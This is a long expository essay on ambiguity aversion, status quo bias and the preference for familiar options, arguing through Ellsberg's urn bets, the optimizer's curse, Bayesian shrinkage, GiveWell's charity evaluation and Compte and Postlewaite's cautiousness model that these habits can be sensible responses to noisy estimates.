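# Ambiguity aversion and the preference for familiar options as responses to noisy estimates

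## Ambiguity aversion, status quo bias and the preference for the familiar

Ambiguity aversion is a preference for bets with known probabilities over bets with unknown ones, when nothing suggests that the unknown ones are worse. Economists and psychologists often discuss it alongside status quo bias, which is choosing the current option more often than its merits explain, and the preference for the familiar, which is favouring options one already understands. Standard decision theory treats all three as mistakes. On a rival view, they are at least partly a sensible response to the fact that people misjudge things they know little about.

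### Telling the three apart

The example of a commuter choosing between the bus and the tram can show how ambiguity aversion, status quo bias and the preference for the familiar differ from one another and from risk aversion, which people often confuse with them.

Suppose a commuter knows from long records that the bus takes 30 minutes on nine days in ten and 90 minutes on the tenth, an average of 36, while the tram takes 40 minutes every day. If she takes the tram, accepting a slower average to avoid the occasional 90-minute trip, she is risk averse. Risk here means uncertainty with known probabilities, as in a bet on a fair coin.

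In a second case, long records again show that the bus is late one day in ten, but the tram line opened last week. The commuter's best guess is that the tram will also be late one day in ten, though one in fifty or one in four would not astonish her. If she takes the bus only because the tram's rate is less certain, she is ambiguity averse. Ambiguity is uncertainty in which the probabilities are themselves unknown or vague. Daniel Ellsberg's 1961 paper *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* gave the word this meaning, using it for a quality of one's information that depends on how much there is, how reliable it is and how far it agrees. Ambiguity can therefore arise even when information is plentiful, as it would if the commuter had ten long reports on the tram that contradicted each other.

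To isolate status quo bias, suppose that a commuter has ridden both a bus and a tram for years, and that the two lines have equally long and identical records, equal fares and stops outside her door. She stays with the bus because it is what she usually takes, and she would be staying with the tram if her employer had given her a tram pass on her first day. *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making* (Samuelson and Zeckhauser, 1988) describes a colleague who ate the same ham and cheese sandwich every working day for 26 years. One day he ordered chicken salad, and he has eaten it every working day since. He may have discovered that he liked it better, but the story also fits status quo bias, with his preference following whatever he ate the day before.

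Finally, suppose the commuter moves back to a city she left long ago, where she has no current route. She picks the bus because hundreds of past rides have taught her what a bus ride is worth to her. A familiar option here is one whose value the agent can estimate with little error. An option can have known odds and still be unfamiliar. Even if the transit authority published precise punctuality figures for the tram, she would not know whether she could read on it.

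In real life, ambiguity aversion, status quo bias and the preference for the familiar mostly lead people to the same choice, because the current option is usually the one they know best and can assign probabilities to.

### Expected utility and the sure-thing principle

The charge that these habits are mistakes rests on expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under uncertainty. The agent gives each possible outcome a number, its utility, which measures how much she wants it. She multiplies each utility by the probability of the outcome and adds up the products:

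expected utility = p₁u₁ + p₂u₂ + … + pₙuₙ

In expected utility theory, a person weights the utility of each outcome by its probability and takes the option with the highest total. If arriving on time is worth 10 to a commuter and arriving late is worth 0, a bus that is on time nine days in ten is worth 9. Risk aversion is consistent with this theory and need not be a mistake. Someone for whom the second hundred dollars adds less utility than the first will take a sure $100 over a coin flip for $200.

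Expected utility theory needs probabilities, but most decisions have no recorded frequencies from which to calculate them. Frank Ramsey in the 1920s and Leonard Savage in 1954 proposed inferring probabilities from a person's choices. If she would rather stake a prize on rain than on snow, she treats rain as more probable. Savage proved that when someone's choices satisfy a short list of conditions, there is exactly one set of probabilities, her subjective probabilities, with which she acts as though she were maximising expected utility. These probabilities can differ between people, and Machina and Siniscalchi (2013) give horse races as an example in *Ambiguity and Ambiguity Aversion*. Anyone who meets Savage's conditions chooses under uncertainty as she would under risk, where the probabilities are known.

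The sure-thing principle is the most important of Savage's conditions for what follows. Under this principle, if two options have the same result when some event happens, the choice between them should not depend on what that result is. Suppose a strike tomorrow would stop both the bus and the tram and leave the commuter at home. Her choice between bus and tram should be the same whether she would enjoy the day at home or hate it. If she knew there would be a strike, she would have no reason to prefer either ticket, and if she knew there would be none, the day at home would be irrelevant. So it is also irrelevant when she doesn't know. Savage thought that hardly any other principle of decision is so readily accepted.

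### Ellsberg's bets

Ellsberg's paper contains two sets of bets in which many thoughtful people break these conditions and, on reflection, want to go on breaking them.

The simpler set uses two urns. The first holds 100 balls, red and black, in a proportion the bettor knows nothing about. The second holds exactly 50 red and 50 black balls. A correct bet pays $100 and a wrong one pays nothing.

| Bet | If red comes up | If black comes up |
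|---|---|---|
| Red, unknown urn | $100 | $0 |
| Black, unknown urn | $0 | $100 |
| Red, 50:50 urn | $100 | $0 |
| Black, 50:50 urn | $0 | $100 |

With either urn, people typically do not care whether they bet on red or black. But when choosing between the urns, most of the people Ellsberg questioned (informally, not in a controlled experiment) preferred the 50:50 urn both for a bet on red and for a bet on black.

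No probabilities are consistent with her preferences for the 50:50 urn. Let p be the bettor's probability of drawing red from the unknown urn and q her probability of drawing red from the 50:50 urn. If she prefers the 50:50 urn when betting on red, q is greater than p. If she also prefers it when betting on black, 1 − q is greater than 1 − p, so q is less than p. Suspecting that the unknown urn holds few red balls can't explain her preferences, because she should then want to bet on black from that urn. Risk aversion can't explain them either. With only two possible payoffs, every expected-utility maximiser, however risk-averse, takes the bet with the better chance of the $100.

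The economist Frank Knight had imagined nearly the same comparison forty years earlier and expected the opposite result. Although Knight is known for distinguishing measurable risk from unmeasurable uncertainty, he thought that someone who did not know the urn's contents would in practice have to bet as if the chances were equal.

The three-colour bets directly test the sure-thing principle. One urn holds 30 red balls and 60 black or yellow balls in unknown proportion.

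| Bet | Red (30) | Black | Yellow | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | $100 | $0 | $0 | exactly 1/3 |
| II | $0 | $100 | $0 | between 0 and 2/3 |
| III | $100 | $0 | $100 | between 1/3 and 1 |
| IV | $0 | $100 | $100 | exactly 2/3 |

People usually choose I over II and IV over III. If r, b and y are the probabilities of red, black and yellow, choosing I over II requires r > b. Choosing IV over III requires b + y > r + y, which simplifies to b > r. Again, no assignment of probabilities is consistent with both choices.

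The table also shows where the sure-thing principle fails. Bets I and II both pay nothing on yellow, and Bets III and IV are the same two bets with that payment raised to $100. Under the principle, a change common to both options should not affect how people rank them. But black and yellow together make up exactly 60 balls, so paying on yellow gives the bet on black known odds and makes the odds of the bet on red unknown. People who care whether the odds are known will therefore reverse their ranking.

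Ellsberg tried these bets on several leading theorists. Paul Samuelson and Gerard Debreu followed the axioms or said they would, while Jacob Marschak cheerfully violated them. Savage himself, when Ellsberg last tested him, also violated them and kept his choices after thinking them over.

### Why the habits look irrational

The complaint against ambiguity aversion is that it leads people to give up money for something that does not improve their odds. Many of Ellsberg's respondents still preferred the known urn when he lowered its share of winning balls to 49 in 100. With a $100 prize, someone whose best estimate for the unknown urn is one half gives up a dollar of expected winnings by that choice, and gains only the knowledge of what her chances are. If she can choose her colour freely, she can get that knowledge without giving up any expected winnings, by tossing a fair coin to decide between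 red and black and then drawing from the unknown urn. If p is the share of red balls, her chance of winning is ½p + ½(1 − p), which is one half whatever the urn contains.

Status quo bias draws a different objection, that it makes a choice depend on the accident of what a person already has. Samuelson and Zeckhauser start from the requirement that only features a person cares about should affect what she picks, so a label such as "current" should make no difference. In one of their questionnaire items, some respondents read that they had inherited cash from a great-uncle and said how they would invest it. Others read that they had inherited a portfolio with a large part already in one of the same investments. Both groups had the same alternatives, and the text said that the tax and commission costs of a change were insignificant. Respondents still leaned towards the investment they had inherited.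 In *The Endowment Effect, Loss Aversion, and Status Quo Bias*, Thaler describes a wine-loving economist who behaves in a similar way. He bought bottles for $10 that would now fetch $200 at auction, but he will neither sell one nor buy another at that price.

Samuelson and Zeckhauser grant that keeping the status quo can be rational, because switching may take money or effort, search may be slow, and a person who once analysed her options carefully can avoid repeating the analysis. But they argue that none of these reasons plays an essential part in most of the questions they asked.

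The objection to preferring the familiar is that expected utility gives no separate weight to how imprecise an estimate is. If the commuter's estimate puts the tram slightly ahead of the bus, and that estimate is her true average expectation, its imprecision is no reason to stay on the bus. The objection holds only if the estimate is the right average, and the defence of the preference starts by questioning that condition.

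### The defence

Ellsberg came close to stating one. He proposed that a cautious person scores each option by mixing two figures, the expected value on her best-guess probabilities and the worst expected value that still seems reasonable:

score = ρ × best guess + (1 − ρ) × worst reasonable case

Here ρ, between 0 and 1, is her confidence in the best guess. With winning worth 6, losing worth 0 and ρ at one quarter, the four bets on the three-colour urn score 2, 0.5, 2.5 and 4, which reproduces the usual choices. Such a person, in Ellsberg's account, does not expect the worst. She acts as if it were somewhat more likely than she really thinks. Ellsberg saw that the rule would also favour present behaviour over innovation, since the uncertainties of an ongoing activity tend to be well-charted ones. (He added that the confidence people have in their routines may be self-deception.)

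What his account lacks is a reason for leaning downward. An imagined defender of Savage in his paper protests that the bad possibilities are already in the average and that the cautious person is counting them twice. If a shaky guess is as likely to be too low as too high, the protest looks fair. The defence from noisy estimates supplies the missing asymmetry. In full it runs:

1. An agent's estimate of what an option is worth equals the true value plus a random error.
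2. Left to itself, the agent picks whichever option has the highest estimate.
3. The errors are larger for unfamiliar options than for familiar ones.
4. So the unfamiliar options that get picked tend to disappoint, and to disappoint more than the familiar ones that get picked.
5. A habit of avoiding unfamiliar options, or of demanding that they look clearly better before switching, limits this loss.
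6. The agent has no easy way to do better, for instance by correcting each estimate by exactly the right amount.

The conclusion is that the habit is reasonable. The argument depends most on the fourth step, which does not assume that anyone is an optimist. Even if the errors are unbiased, an option that happens to look better than it is has a better chance of being picked, so the estimates of picked options tend to be too high (statisticians and decision analysts call this the optimizer's curse). The fifth step is open to challenge because a habit of avoidance also rejects unfamiliar options that really are good. So is the sixth, because an agent able to work out the right correction for each estimate would apply it and have no need for a blanket habit.

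The argument as it stands supports only a preference for the familiar. It extends to ambiguity aversion if vague probabilities make estimates of value noisier, and to status quo bias if the agent knows the current option best. Both conditions often hold, but each can fail. The heir in the questionnaire has just received the portfolio, and the question describes the prospects of every investment in the same terms. Unless he infers that his great-uncle had good reasons for buying those shares, he knows them no better than the other investments, and the argument does not justify keeping them.

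### What "rational" can mean

Someone who calls these habits rational may be making any of three claims, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for another.

The most demanding test of rationality is whether an ideal reasoner, with unlimited time and no errors of calculation, would choose the same way. On Savage's view, such a reasoner would satisfy his conditions. Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008), in *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity*, borrow a softer test: a choice is rational if the person does not regret it after someone has walked her through the analysis without giving her new facts. Ellsberg's theorists who stuck to their choices appear to pass. Al-Najjar and Weinstein reply that these theorists have been shown only part of the analysis, and that the same preferences lead to embarrassing behaviour when decisions unfold over time.

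A more modest claim is that the habit is a good rule for a limited agent. Given what she can know and compute, it does well on average over the situations she meets, though it may misfire in some of them. Al-Najjar and Weinstein themselves explain the Ellsberg choices this way. Outside the laboratory, a stranger who offers a bet on an urn only he has looked into may well have rigged it, so wariness serves people well. They carry it into experiments where nobody can tamper with the odds. Al-Najjar and Weinstein regard the laboratory choice as a mistake but the habit behind it as sound. The numbered defence is a claim of this modest sort. It would meet the ideal standard only if the habit happened to match the correction a perfect reasoner would make.

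Lastly, one may mean that the habit is a product of selection, meaning it exists because the animals, people or firms that had it outlasted those that did not. This claim needs historical or comparative evidence, which the six premises do not provide. It also gives less reason to think that the habit benefits the person who has it. Selection favors survival and reproduction, which can differ from what she wants, and it acted in past environments. For example, a wariness of strange food that kept her ancestors alive may now keep her from eating food she would enjoy.

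## Why a poorly understood option is overvalued when it is chosen

The main argument for preferring familiar options is that an agent who picks whatever looks best will tend to be disappointed, most of all by options she understands poorly. The size of her disappointment depends on how many options she compares, how much they really differ and how noisy her estimates are.

### The optimizer's curse

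*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) gave this effect its name. The paper is written for decision analysts, who estimate the value of each of a client's options and recommend the one with the highest estimate. In its simplest example, a client has three options, all worth exactly zero. The analyst's estimate of each contains a normally distributed random error with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. Each estimate is unbiased, but the highest will be above zero unless all three are below zero, which happens only one time in eight. On average the highest estimate is 0.85, so a client who expects to receive the estimated value will be disappointed by an average of 0.85.

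The average disappointment grows with the number of options, from 0.56 standard deviations of the errors with two options to 1.03 with four and 1.54 with ten.

Three options of identical value are the worst case. When one option really is much better than the others, the client usually gets it on its merits, and its error is then about as likely to be negative as positive. Smith and Winkler simulated this by spacing the true values of the three options evenly, but a mistake in the simulation made the disappointment look much smaller than it is. Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*, published new figures:

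| Gap between neighbouring true values | Disappointment as first published | Corrected disappointment | Chance of picking the best option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 1 | 0.22 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 98% |

So even when the best option beats the next by a full standard deviation of the error, the client should expect to lose about half a standard deviation against the forecast. (The uncorrected figures are still in circulation, for instance in Ben-Haim's *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (2019).)

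Ben-Haim also gives a short proof that the average disappointment can never be negative. Call the option with the highest true value the best one. The client chooses the option with the highest estimate, so the chosen option's estimate is at least as high as the best option's, while its true value is at most as high. The chosen option's error, its estimate minus its true value, is therefore at least as great as the best option's. The best option's error averages zero because which option is best does not depend on the estimates, so the chosen option's error must average zero or more. The proof does not require errors to be normal or independent of one another.

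The size of the effect depends on whether the errors are independent. Suppose two options are equally good, and each estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low by the same amount. If the errors are independent, there is a 75% chance that at least one estimate is too high, and the client will pick that one. If both estimates rest on the same guess, as when two plans for drilling an oil field use one figure for the oil in the ground, both are too high half the time and too low the other half, so the disappointment averages zero.

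This overestimation does not yet give anyone a reason to choose differently. The statistician Andrew Gelman points out in *The optimizer's curse* (2026) that the curse is the over-optimistic forecast, and that the decision itself may be perfectly good. In the example with three worthless options, the client loses nothing by taking the one with the highest estimate. More generally, if all the estimates are equally noisy and nothing else distinguishes the options, the one with the highest estimate is still the best choice. The commuter should expect less from it than she estimated.

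### When one option is harder to judge

The choice itself can go wrong when some estimates are noisier than others. Suppose the commuter scores transit lines on a scale where an average line is worth 0. Her prior, which is what she believes about a line before she looks into it, is the same for the bus and the tram. It has a mean of 0 and a variance of 4, so the true values of lines typically differ from the average by about 2 points. She has ridden the bus for months, so the error in her estimate of it has a variance of only 1. She judges the tram from a leaflet and a friend's remark, and the error in that estimate has a variance of 16, or a typical size of 4 points.

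Suppose also that she follows the naive rule, which is to take whichever option has the highest raw estimate. To see what happens, consider the gap between her two estimates. It is made up of four independent pieces, namely the two true values and the two errors, and their variances add up:

variance of the gap = 4 + 4 + 1 + 16 = 25

The standard deviation of the gap is therefore 5. The tram and the bus are equally likely to have the higher estimate, so she takes each half the time. On average, the higher estimate exceeds the lower one by 5 × √(2/π), or about 3.99 points.

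If true values and estimation errors are normally distributed, each accounts on average for a share of the chosen option's lead equal to its share of the variance in the estimates.

- When she takes the tram, the error in the tram's estimate accounts for 16/25 of the lead, so she overvalues the tram by about 2.55 points.
- When she takes the bus, the error in the bus's estimate accounts for 1/25 of the lead, and she overvalues the bus by about 0.16.
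- The true value of whichever line she takes accounts for 4/25 of the lead, which is about 0.64 points.

The unfamiliar option thus disappoints her sixteen times as much as the familiar one, although neither estimate is biased. Ellsberg's account of the cautious person lacked this asymmetry.

The trams she takes are worth 0.64 on average, and so are the buses. She is more disappointed with the tram because she expected 3.19 from it and only 0.80 from the bus. What she loses by following the naive rule is the extra value she would have obtained by making better use of the same two estimates, which her disappointment doesn't measure.

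### Shrinking the estimates

Smith and Winkler propose to treat each estimate as evidence about the true value and to combine it with the prior by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence. When the prior and the errors are both normal, this comes down to moving each estimate part of the way back toward the prior mean, which statisticians call shrinkage:

weight = prior variance / (prior variance + noise variance)

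corrected estimate = prior mean + weight × (estimate − prior mean)

The weight is the share of the variation in the estimates that comes from real differences between options. For the bus it is 4/(4 + 1) = 0.8. For the tram it is 4/(4 + 16) = 0.2, so only a fifth of the gap between the tram's estimate and the average is likely to be real. If the commuter's estimates are 3 for the bus and 6 for the tram, the corrected figures are 2.4 and 1.2, so she should take the bus even though the tram's original estimate was twice as high.

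The correction also explains how an unbiased estimate can mislead. Her estimate of the tram is unbiased because, if she judged a tram of some fixed true value many times, her estimates would average out at that value. When she chooses, however, she needs the average true value of all the trams she would score at 6, which is 1.2. Choosing the option with the highest corrected value no longer introduces a bias, because that value already takes all her estimates into account. She does not need to penalise the tram further for being uncertain, apart from any ordinary risk aversion.

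The corrected estimates have variances of 3.2 for the bus and 0.8 for the tram, so the gap between them has a variance of 4 and a standard deviation of 2. By the same reasoning as before, the line she takes is now worth about 0.80 on average, up from 0.64. Choosing at random would give her an average of 0, and knowing the true values would give her about 1.13, so the correction recovers about a third of the value she was losing to errors in her estimates.

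Shrinkage moves estimates toward the average, which lowers high ones and raises low ones, so it doesn't make the commuter avoid the tram. If she scores the bus at −3 and the tram at −6, the corrected figures are −2.4 and −1.2, and she should switch from the bus to the tram. Her tram score comes from a leaflet and is weak evidence that the tram is bad, while her bus score comes from months of riding and is strong evidence. Because high and low estimates are equally common here, she still takes the tram half the time. The correction changes her decision about one time in five, as often from the bus to the tram as the reverse.

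The quality of her reasons does change. With corrected estimates, the buses she takes are worth 1.28 on average and the trams she takes 0.32. She mostly takes the bus because she knows it is good, and the tram because she knows the bus is bad.

Ellsberg's formula mixed the best guess with the worst reasonable case, which can only lower an estimate. Mixing the best guess with the average lowers it only if it was above average, so a habit of preferring familiar options whatever their estimates needs some further reason.

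One such reason is the number of options. In *The best cause will disappoint you*, the pseudonymous blogger titotal simulated a charity evaluator choosing among 30 programmes. The number of lives a programme really saved varied with a standard deviation of 100. The errors in the estimates had a standard deviation of 50 for 15 "grounded" programmes and 200 for 15 "speculative" ones. These are the commuter's numbers multiplied by 50, so the shrinkage weights are again 0.8 and 0.2, but the results are very different. Under the naive rule, the evaluator picked a speculative programme 93% of the time, usually wrongly. Ignoring the speculative programmes and picking the grounded one with the highest estimate saved nearly twice as many lives. After shrinkage, the evaluator picked a grounded programme 90% of the time and saved more lives than under either other policy.

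With 15 familiar and 15 unfamiliar programmes, at least one of each kind will nearly always have an estimate well above average. The final choice is then between two high estimates, where shrinkage favours the better-measured option. Shrinkage would favour the unfamiliar option if the familiar one looked bad, but this rarely happens because another familiar option nearly always looks good. So someone choosing the best of many will lean heavily toward options she can judge well, even if she doesn't dislike uncertainty.

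How strongly to favour familiar options depends on how much the true effects vary, as well as on the noise. titotal notes that if one class of programmes is twice as hard to judge as another but its true effects are also twice as spread out, both classes get the same weight. So high estimates in an unfamiliar field may deserve to be taken seriously if some of its options are superb and others are dreadful.

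### Karnofsky's case for well-evidenced charities

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, had used this reasoning in *Why we can't take expected value estimates literally (even when they're unbiased)* (2011) to defend a preference for well-understood options against donors who thought GiveWell cared too much about strong evidence. A donor might argue that a rough calculation shows a programme to be extraordinarily effective, that the calculation is as likely to be too pessimistic as too optimistic, and that one should therefore give to that programme. Karnofsky objects that this approach does not mark an option down for being poorly understood. It implies that someone who could save a drowning child by ruining a $1,000 suit would have to let the child drown if he guessed wildly that $1,000 of medical research would save two lives.

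His clearest illustration compares a restaurant with three reviews averaging 5 stars to one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75. Most people would trust the second rating more, and the website BeerAdvocate had a formula that likewise gave more weight to averages based on more reviews. It in effect gave every beer ten imaginary reviews at the site's average score, which was 3.66 at the time, and averaged them with the real ones. Applied to the restaurants, the formula gives the first about 3.97 and the second about 4.70.

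Adding imaginary reviews is another form of the shrinkage formula. Averaging more reviews reduces the noise, and ten imaginary reviews are the right number if the variance of a single review's error is ten times the variance of the beers' real quality.

Karnofsky applies the same reasoning to Pascal's mugging, a puzzle in which a stranger demands a few dollars and threatens to cause some enormous harm if he doesn't get them. However unlikely the threat, a big enough harm seems to make it worth paying. But if the prior has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the error in a claim of size X has a standard deviation of X, shrinkage reduces the claim to X/(X² + 1). That is about 0.1 for a claim of 10 and about 0.01 for a claim of 100, so the more extravagant threat should carry less weight.

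That result depends heavily on the assumption that both distributions are normal. In the comments under the post, the philosopher Toby Ord agreed with adjusting estimates toward a prior but denied that a normal or log-normal prior is right for the mugger. If extreme values are more common than a normal prior allows, an extreme estimate is more likely to be true and should shrink less. Ord also observed that Karnofsky was criticising the use of raw estimates, and that maximising expected value is fine if it is calculated correctly. He added that he would adjust below-average estimates upward.

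Shrinkage works in both directions, but Karnofsky still ends up preferring charities with strong evidence, for two reasons. First, donors compare the charities with the highest estimates, as in titotal's simulation. Second, his prior reflects his view that it is hard to do good with donations and GiveWell's experience that the longer its staff examined an estimate, the more unwarranted optimism they found. This optimism is a separate problem from the optimizer's curse, because it biased the raw estimates upward before anyone chose among them. GiveWell therefore tended to prefer charities with very strong evidence and reasonably high estimates to charities with weak evidence and very high estimates.

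### Where the prior comes from

Karnofsky presented his corrections as intuitions. He thought that a formal prior would leave out much of what he knew, and that it was better to state an intuition openly and let others criticise it. He also saw that the size of the correction can greatly change a ranking. BeerAdvocate gave no justification for using ten imaginary reviews, and he believed it had once used more. When the number changed, little-known beers with high scores overtook the mainstream ones that had dominated the list.

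The commuter's choice is just as sensitive. With estimates of 3 for the bus and 6 for the tram, she should prefer the bus only if the prior variance is below 14. If transit lines vary more than that, the tram still ranks first after shrinkage. The tram also ranks first if the variance is 4, as before, but the average line is worth more than 2, because its estimate then shrinks toward a higher value. So even if she knows very well how noisy her estimates are, she may not know which line to take.

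Christian Smith, a former GiveWell analyst (not the Smith of Smith and Winkler), bases an objection on this difficulty in *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019). He accepts that the curse is real and thinks people who compare charities should worry about it. But he argues that the Bayesian remedy suits organisations that have many past estimates, along with precise measurements of how things turned out, and that most philanthropic decisions have no such record. He borrows the term "wrong-way reduction" for a proposal that replaces a hard problem with a simple procedure requiring something people usually lack. He also objects to filling the gap by treating every possibility as equally likely, because "a state of ignorance is not a probability distribution".

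Smith also turns the argument against Karnofsky, arguing that anyone who really has a prior can draw it and so can do the calculation. If Karnofsky thinks the explicit calculation is rarely reasonable, he may be using ordinary good judgment, which Smith does not object to but would not call Bayesian.

This is a fair complaint about the label, but it doesn't justify using the raw estimates. Taking an estimate at face value means giving it a weight of 1, which in the formula corresponds to a prior with unlimited variance. The commuter would have to believe that a transit line worth a million points is no more surprising than one worth two. Karnofsky replies similarly to people who say that their prior is too weak to matter. Even a rough sense of how past actions turned out can count for a lot against a very noisy estimate.

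People can sometimes also learn the prior from the estimates themselves. Suppose the commuter had leaflet-based scores for hundreds of lines, and the scores had a variance of 20. If she knew that noise contributed 16 of that, she could infer that the true values have a variance of 4. Statisticians call this empirical Bayes. It requires many comparable options and a known level of noise, and titotal lists reasons why charity evaluators seldom have either. They observe only estimates, never true effects, and the areas with data good enough to reveal the size of the errors tend to be those where the errors were small anyway. Errors may also be correlated across similar programmes, which would make a correction that assumes independence too strong. An estimate that has survived several rounds of scrutiny may need less correction than a fresh one, though it is hard to say how much less.

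According to titotal, GiveWell makes no general adjustment for the optimizer's curse, but it shrinks some estimates individually, by amounts chosen by judgment. For deworming programmes, where the evidence for higher incomes came almost entirely from follow-ups to one experiment, it multiplied the measured effect by 0.13.

The missing prior supports one premise in the defence of preferring the familiar, that an agent has no easy way to correct each estimate by the right amount. But if the commuter doesn't know how much lines differ, or how good the average one is, she also can't say how large her caution margin should be, which is how far the tram's estimate should exceed the value of the bus before she switches.

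## When avoiding the unfamiliar does the work of a Bayesian correction

A commuter who doesn't know how far to shrink her estimate of the tram may still notice that she does better when she switches from the bus only if the tram looks clearly better. In *Cautiousness*, Compte and Postlewaite (2012) built an economic model of people in this position. Their example is Tom, who must choose between two unfamiliar alternatives. Tom knows Savage's theory, thinks hard about which probabilities to use and works out which alternative has the higher expected utility. He still hesitates, because his probabilities are little better than guesses. The calculation would come out the same if he had reached those probabilities with far more information, yet he feels he should be more careful when he knows less.

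### Choosing between two rules

Compte and Postlewaite object to the usual reply that Tom should put a probability distribution over the probabilities he is unsure of, because he would be even less sure of that distribution. To shrink one estimate correctly, he needs to know the prior mean, the prior variance and the noise variance. If he has only a rough hint about the prior mean, he also needs to know how much the mean varies and how noisy the hint is, which brings the total to five numbers.

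Compte and Postlewaite also point to an odd prediction, which they regard as an artefact of assuming that people know things they don't. Suppose several people guess the number of coins in a jar, and each knows the right prior and correctly shrinks their estimate toward its mean. Once their estimates are noisy enough, giving them less time to look brings their answers closer together, because everyone moves toward the same mean, and with almost no time they would all say the same number.

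In Compte and Postlewaite's model, an agent chooses between a familiar option, whose value she knows exactly, and an unfamiliar one, for which she has an unbiased but noisy estimate. She considers only two rules: the naive rule and a cautious rule with a fixed margin. She doesn't know how values and errors are distributed, but she knows which rule gives her better results on average in her kind of situation. Compte and Postlewaite don't specify how she learned this, though experience is the natural guess. They say she could do so "without understanding probability at all".

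The restriction to a few rules matters because an agent who could compare every possible rule would find the Bayesian one and behave as if she knew all the distributions. Compte and Postlewaite (2019), in *Ignorance and Uncertainty*, turned the restriction into a general method for economic models.

### How large the margin should be

Anyone who does know the distributions can work out the best margin. Compte and Postlewaite assume that the true difference between the options and the error in the estimate are normal and independent, and that the difference has nothing to do with how good the familiar option happens to be. Four quantities then settle the matter:

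- A is the familiar option's average advantage, meaning how much more it is worth than the unfamiliar one on average.
- V is the variance of the true difference between them.
- N is the variance of the noise in the estimate.
- r is the agent's risk aversion, which is 0 if she cares only about averages.

Suppose the tram's estimate exceeds the bus's value by m points. Before she looked, the commuter expected the tram to trail by A. Shrinkage combines the two, giving the observed lead a weight of w = V / (V + N):

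expected true lead of the tram = w × m − (1 − w) × A

If she cares only about averages, she should switch when this is positive, which happens when m exceeds (N / V) × A.

A risk-averse commuter also dislikes the uncertainty that remains after she has seen the estimate. That uncertainty has a variance of (1 − w) × V, and with the utility function in the model it costs her r / 2 times as much. Subtracting this cost from the expected lead and solving for m gives

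best margin = (N / V) × A + r × N / 2

The estimated lead required for switching is the average advantage multiplied by N / V. If the noise variance is four times the variance of the true differences, each point of average advantage requires four points of estimated lead. When the noise is overwhelming, the required lead is so large that she should practically never switch. Following the estimates would then amount to choosing at random, and she does better by always taking the option that is better on average. When options differ widely, V is large, so the estimates are more informative and a small lead is enough.

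The quantity r × N / 2 does not depend on A, so a risk-averse person should require the unfamiliar option to have some estimated lead even when the two options are equally good on average. If V = 4, N = 16 and r = 0.5, the remaining variance is 3.2, which lowers the unfamiliar option's value to the commuter by 0.8 points. Each point of estimated lead counts for a fifth of a true point, so she needs four more estimated points to make up for this.

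Compte and Postlewaite prove that, for someone choosing between only a naive rule and a cautious one, the cautious rule does better if its margin is no larger than the best margin. With A = 1, V = 4 and no risk aversion, a margin of 1 is therefore sure to help once the noise variance reaches 4. If the noise is small enough, the naive rule outperforms the cautious one, because the margin then mostly makes her turn down trams that really are better.

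### A familiar option worth 1

Suppose the commuter knows from years of riding that the bus is worth exactly 1 on a scale where the average line is worth 0. As before, the true values of trams have a mean of 0 and a variance of 4, and the noise in her estimate has a variance of 16. She is not risk averse. The familiar option's average advantage is 1, so the best margin is (16 / 4) × 1 = 4, and she should switch when her estimate of the tram's value is above 5.

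| Margin | Switches when the tram's estimate exceeds | How often she switches | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (naive rule) | 1 | 41% | 0.94 |
| 2 | 3 | 25% | 1.03 |
| 4 | 5 | 13% | 1.06 |
| 6 | 7 | 6% | 1.05 |
| 10 | 11 | 0.7% | 1.01 |
| Never switches | – | 0% | 1.00 |

The naive rule does worse than ignoring trams. The trams she takes under it have an average estimated value of 4.2 but an average true value of 0.85, while the bus she gives up is worth 1. With the margin of 4, the trams she takes are worth 1.45 on average.

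In this example, shrinkage multiplies the tram's estimate by 0.2, so an estimate of 5 becomes 1, the same as the bus. The cautious commuter's margin sets the same threshold, so the cautious commuter and the Bayesian switch on exactly the same occasions, though the cautious one never corrects an estimate.

The gains are modest, since even someone who knew every tram's true value would average only 1.40. But the commuter doesn't need the exact margin to benefit, because every margin in the table beats the naive rule. A margin 2 points too large lowers her average about half as much as one 2 points too small. She can also tell from experience which way to adjust it. At the best margin, the trams that only just clear it are worth as much as the bus. If those trams keep turning out worse than the bus, she should raise the margin, and if they keep turning out better, she should lower it.

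### Four habits explained as caution

Compte and Postlewaite think that several behaviours with separate names are all cases of avoiding unfamiliar options because estimates of them are noisy. In their account of status quo bias, a person finds her current option easier to evaluate than the alternatives. Because her view of the alternatives is noisy and she is risk averse, she leans toward what she has. People also learn more about the options they choose than about those they don't, so they have reason to keep favouring the sort of option they chose before. Psychologists may call this rationalising a past choice.

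Their account of the winner's curse relies instead on the average advantage. Thaler (1988) explains the curse using the example of oil companies bidding for drilling rights that are worth the same to all of them. Each company's experts make an unbiased estimate, but the company with the highest estimate tends to win the auction and to have overestimated. Thaler also describes 48 classroom auctions of jars that were each worth $8, which the students didn't know. The students' average estimate was $5.13, but the average winning bid was $10.01, so winners lost about $2 on average.

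Compte and Postlewaite treat not buying as the familiar option, with a known gain of zero, and buying as the unfamiliar one. If always buying would lose money on average, the company should buy only when its estimate shows a clear profit. More competitors lower the average gain from always buying, so the company should require a larger estimated profit as their number grows.

The model extends to choices with some consequences now and others later. A person sees the present difference between two options clearly but has only a noisy estimate of the future difference. She does better by giving that estimate less weight, or none if the noise is enormous. If the future difference has a variance of 4 and its noise a variance of 16, the right weight is one fifth. An observer would call her impatient, even if she cares about next year as much as today. This caution shrinks a noisy future advantage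 whichever option has it, so it doesn't favour either option in advance.

Ambiguity aversion is the hardest of the four to explain this way. Compte and Postlewaite suggest that people judge a bet with vague odds less accurately than one with stated odds, and that ordinary risk aversion then makes them cautious about the vague one. They define a bet's value as the sure amount of money a person would accept in its place. They also assume that the two bets are equally valuable on average, which is not true of Ellsberg's two urns.

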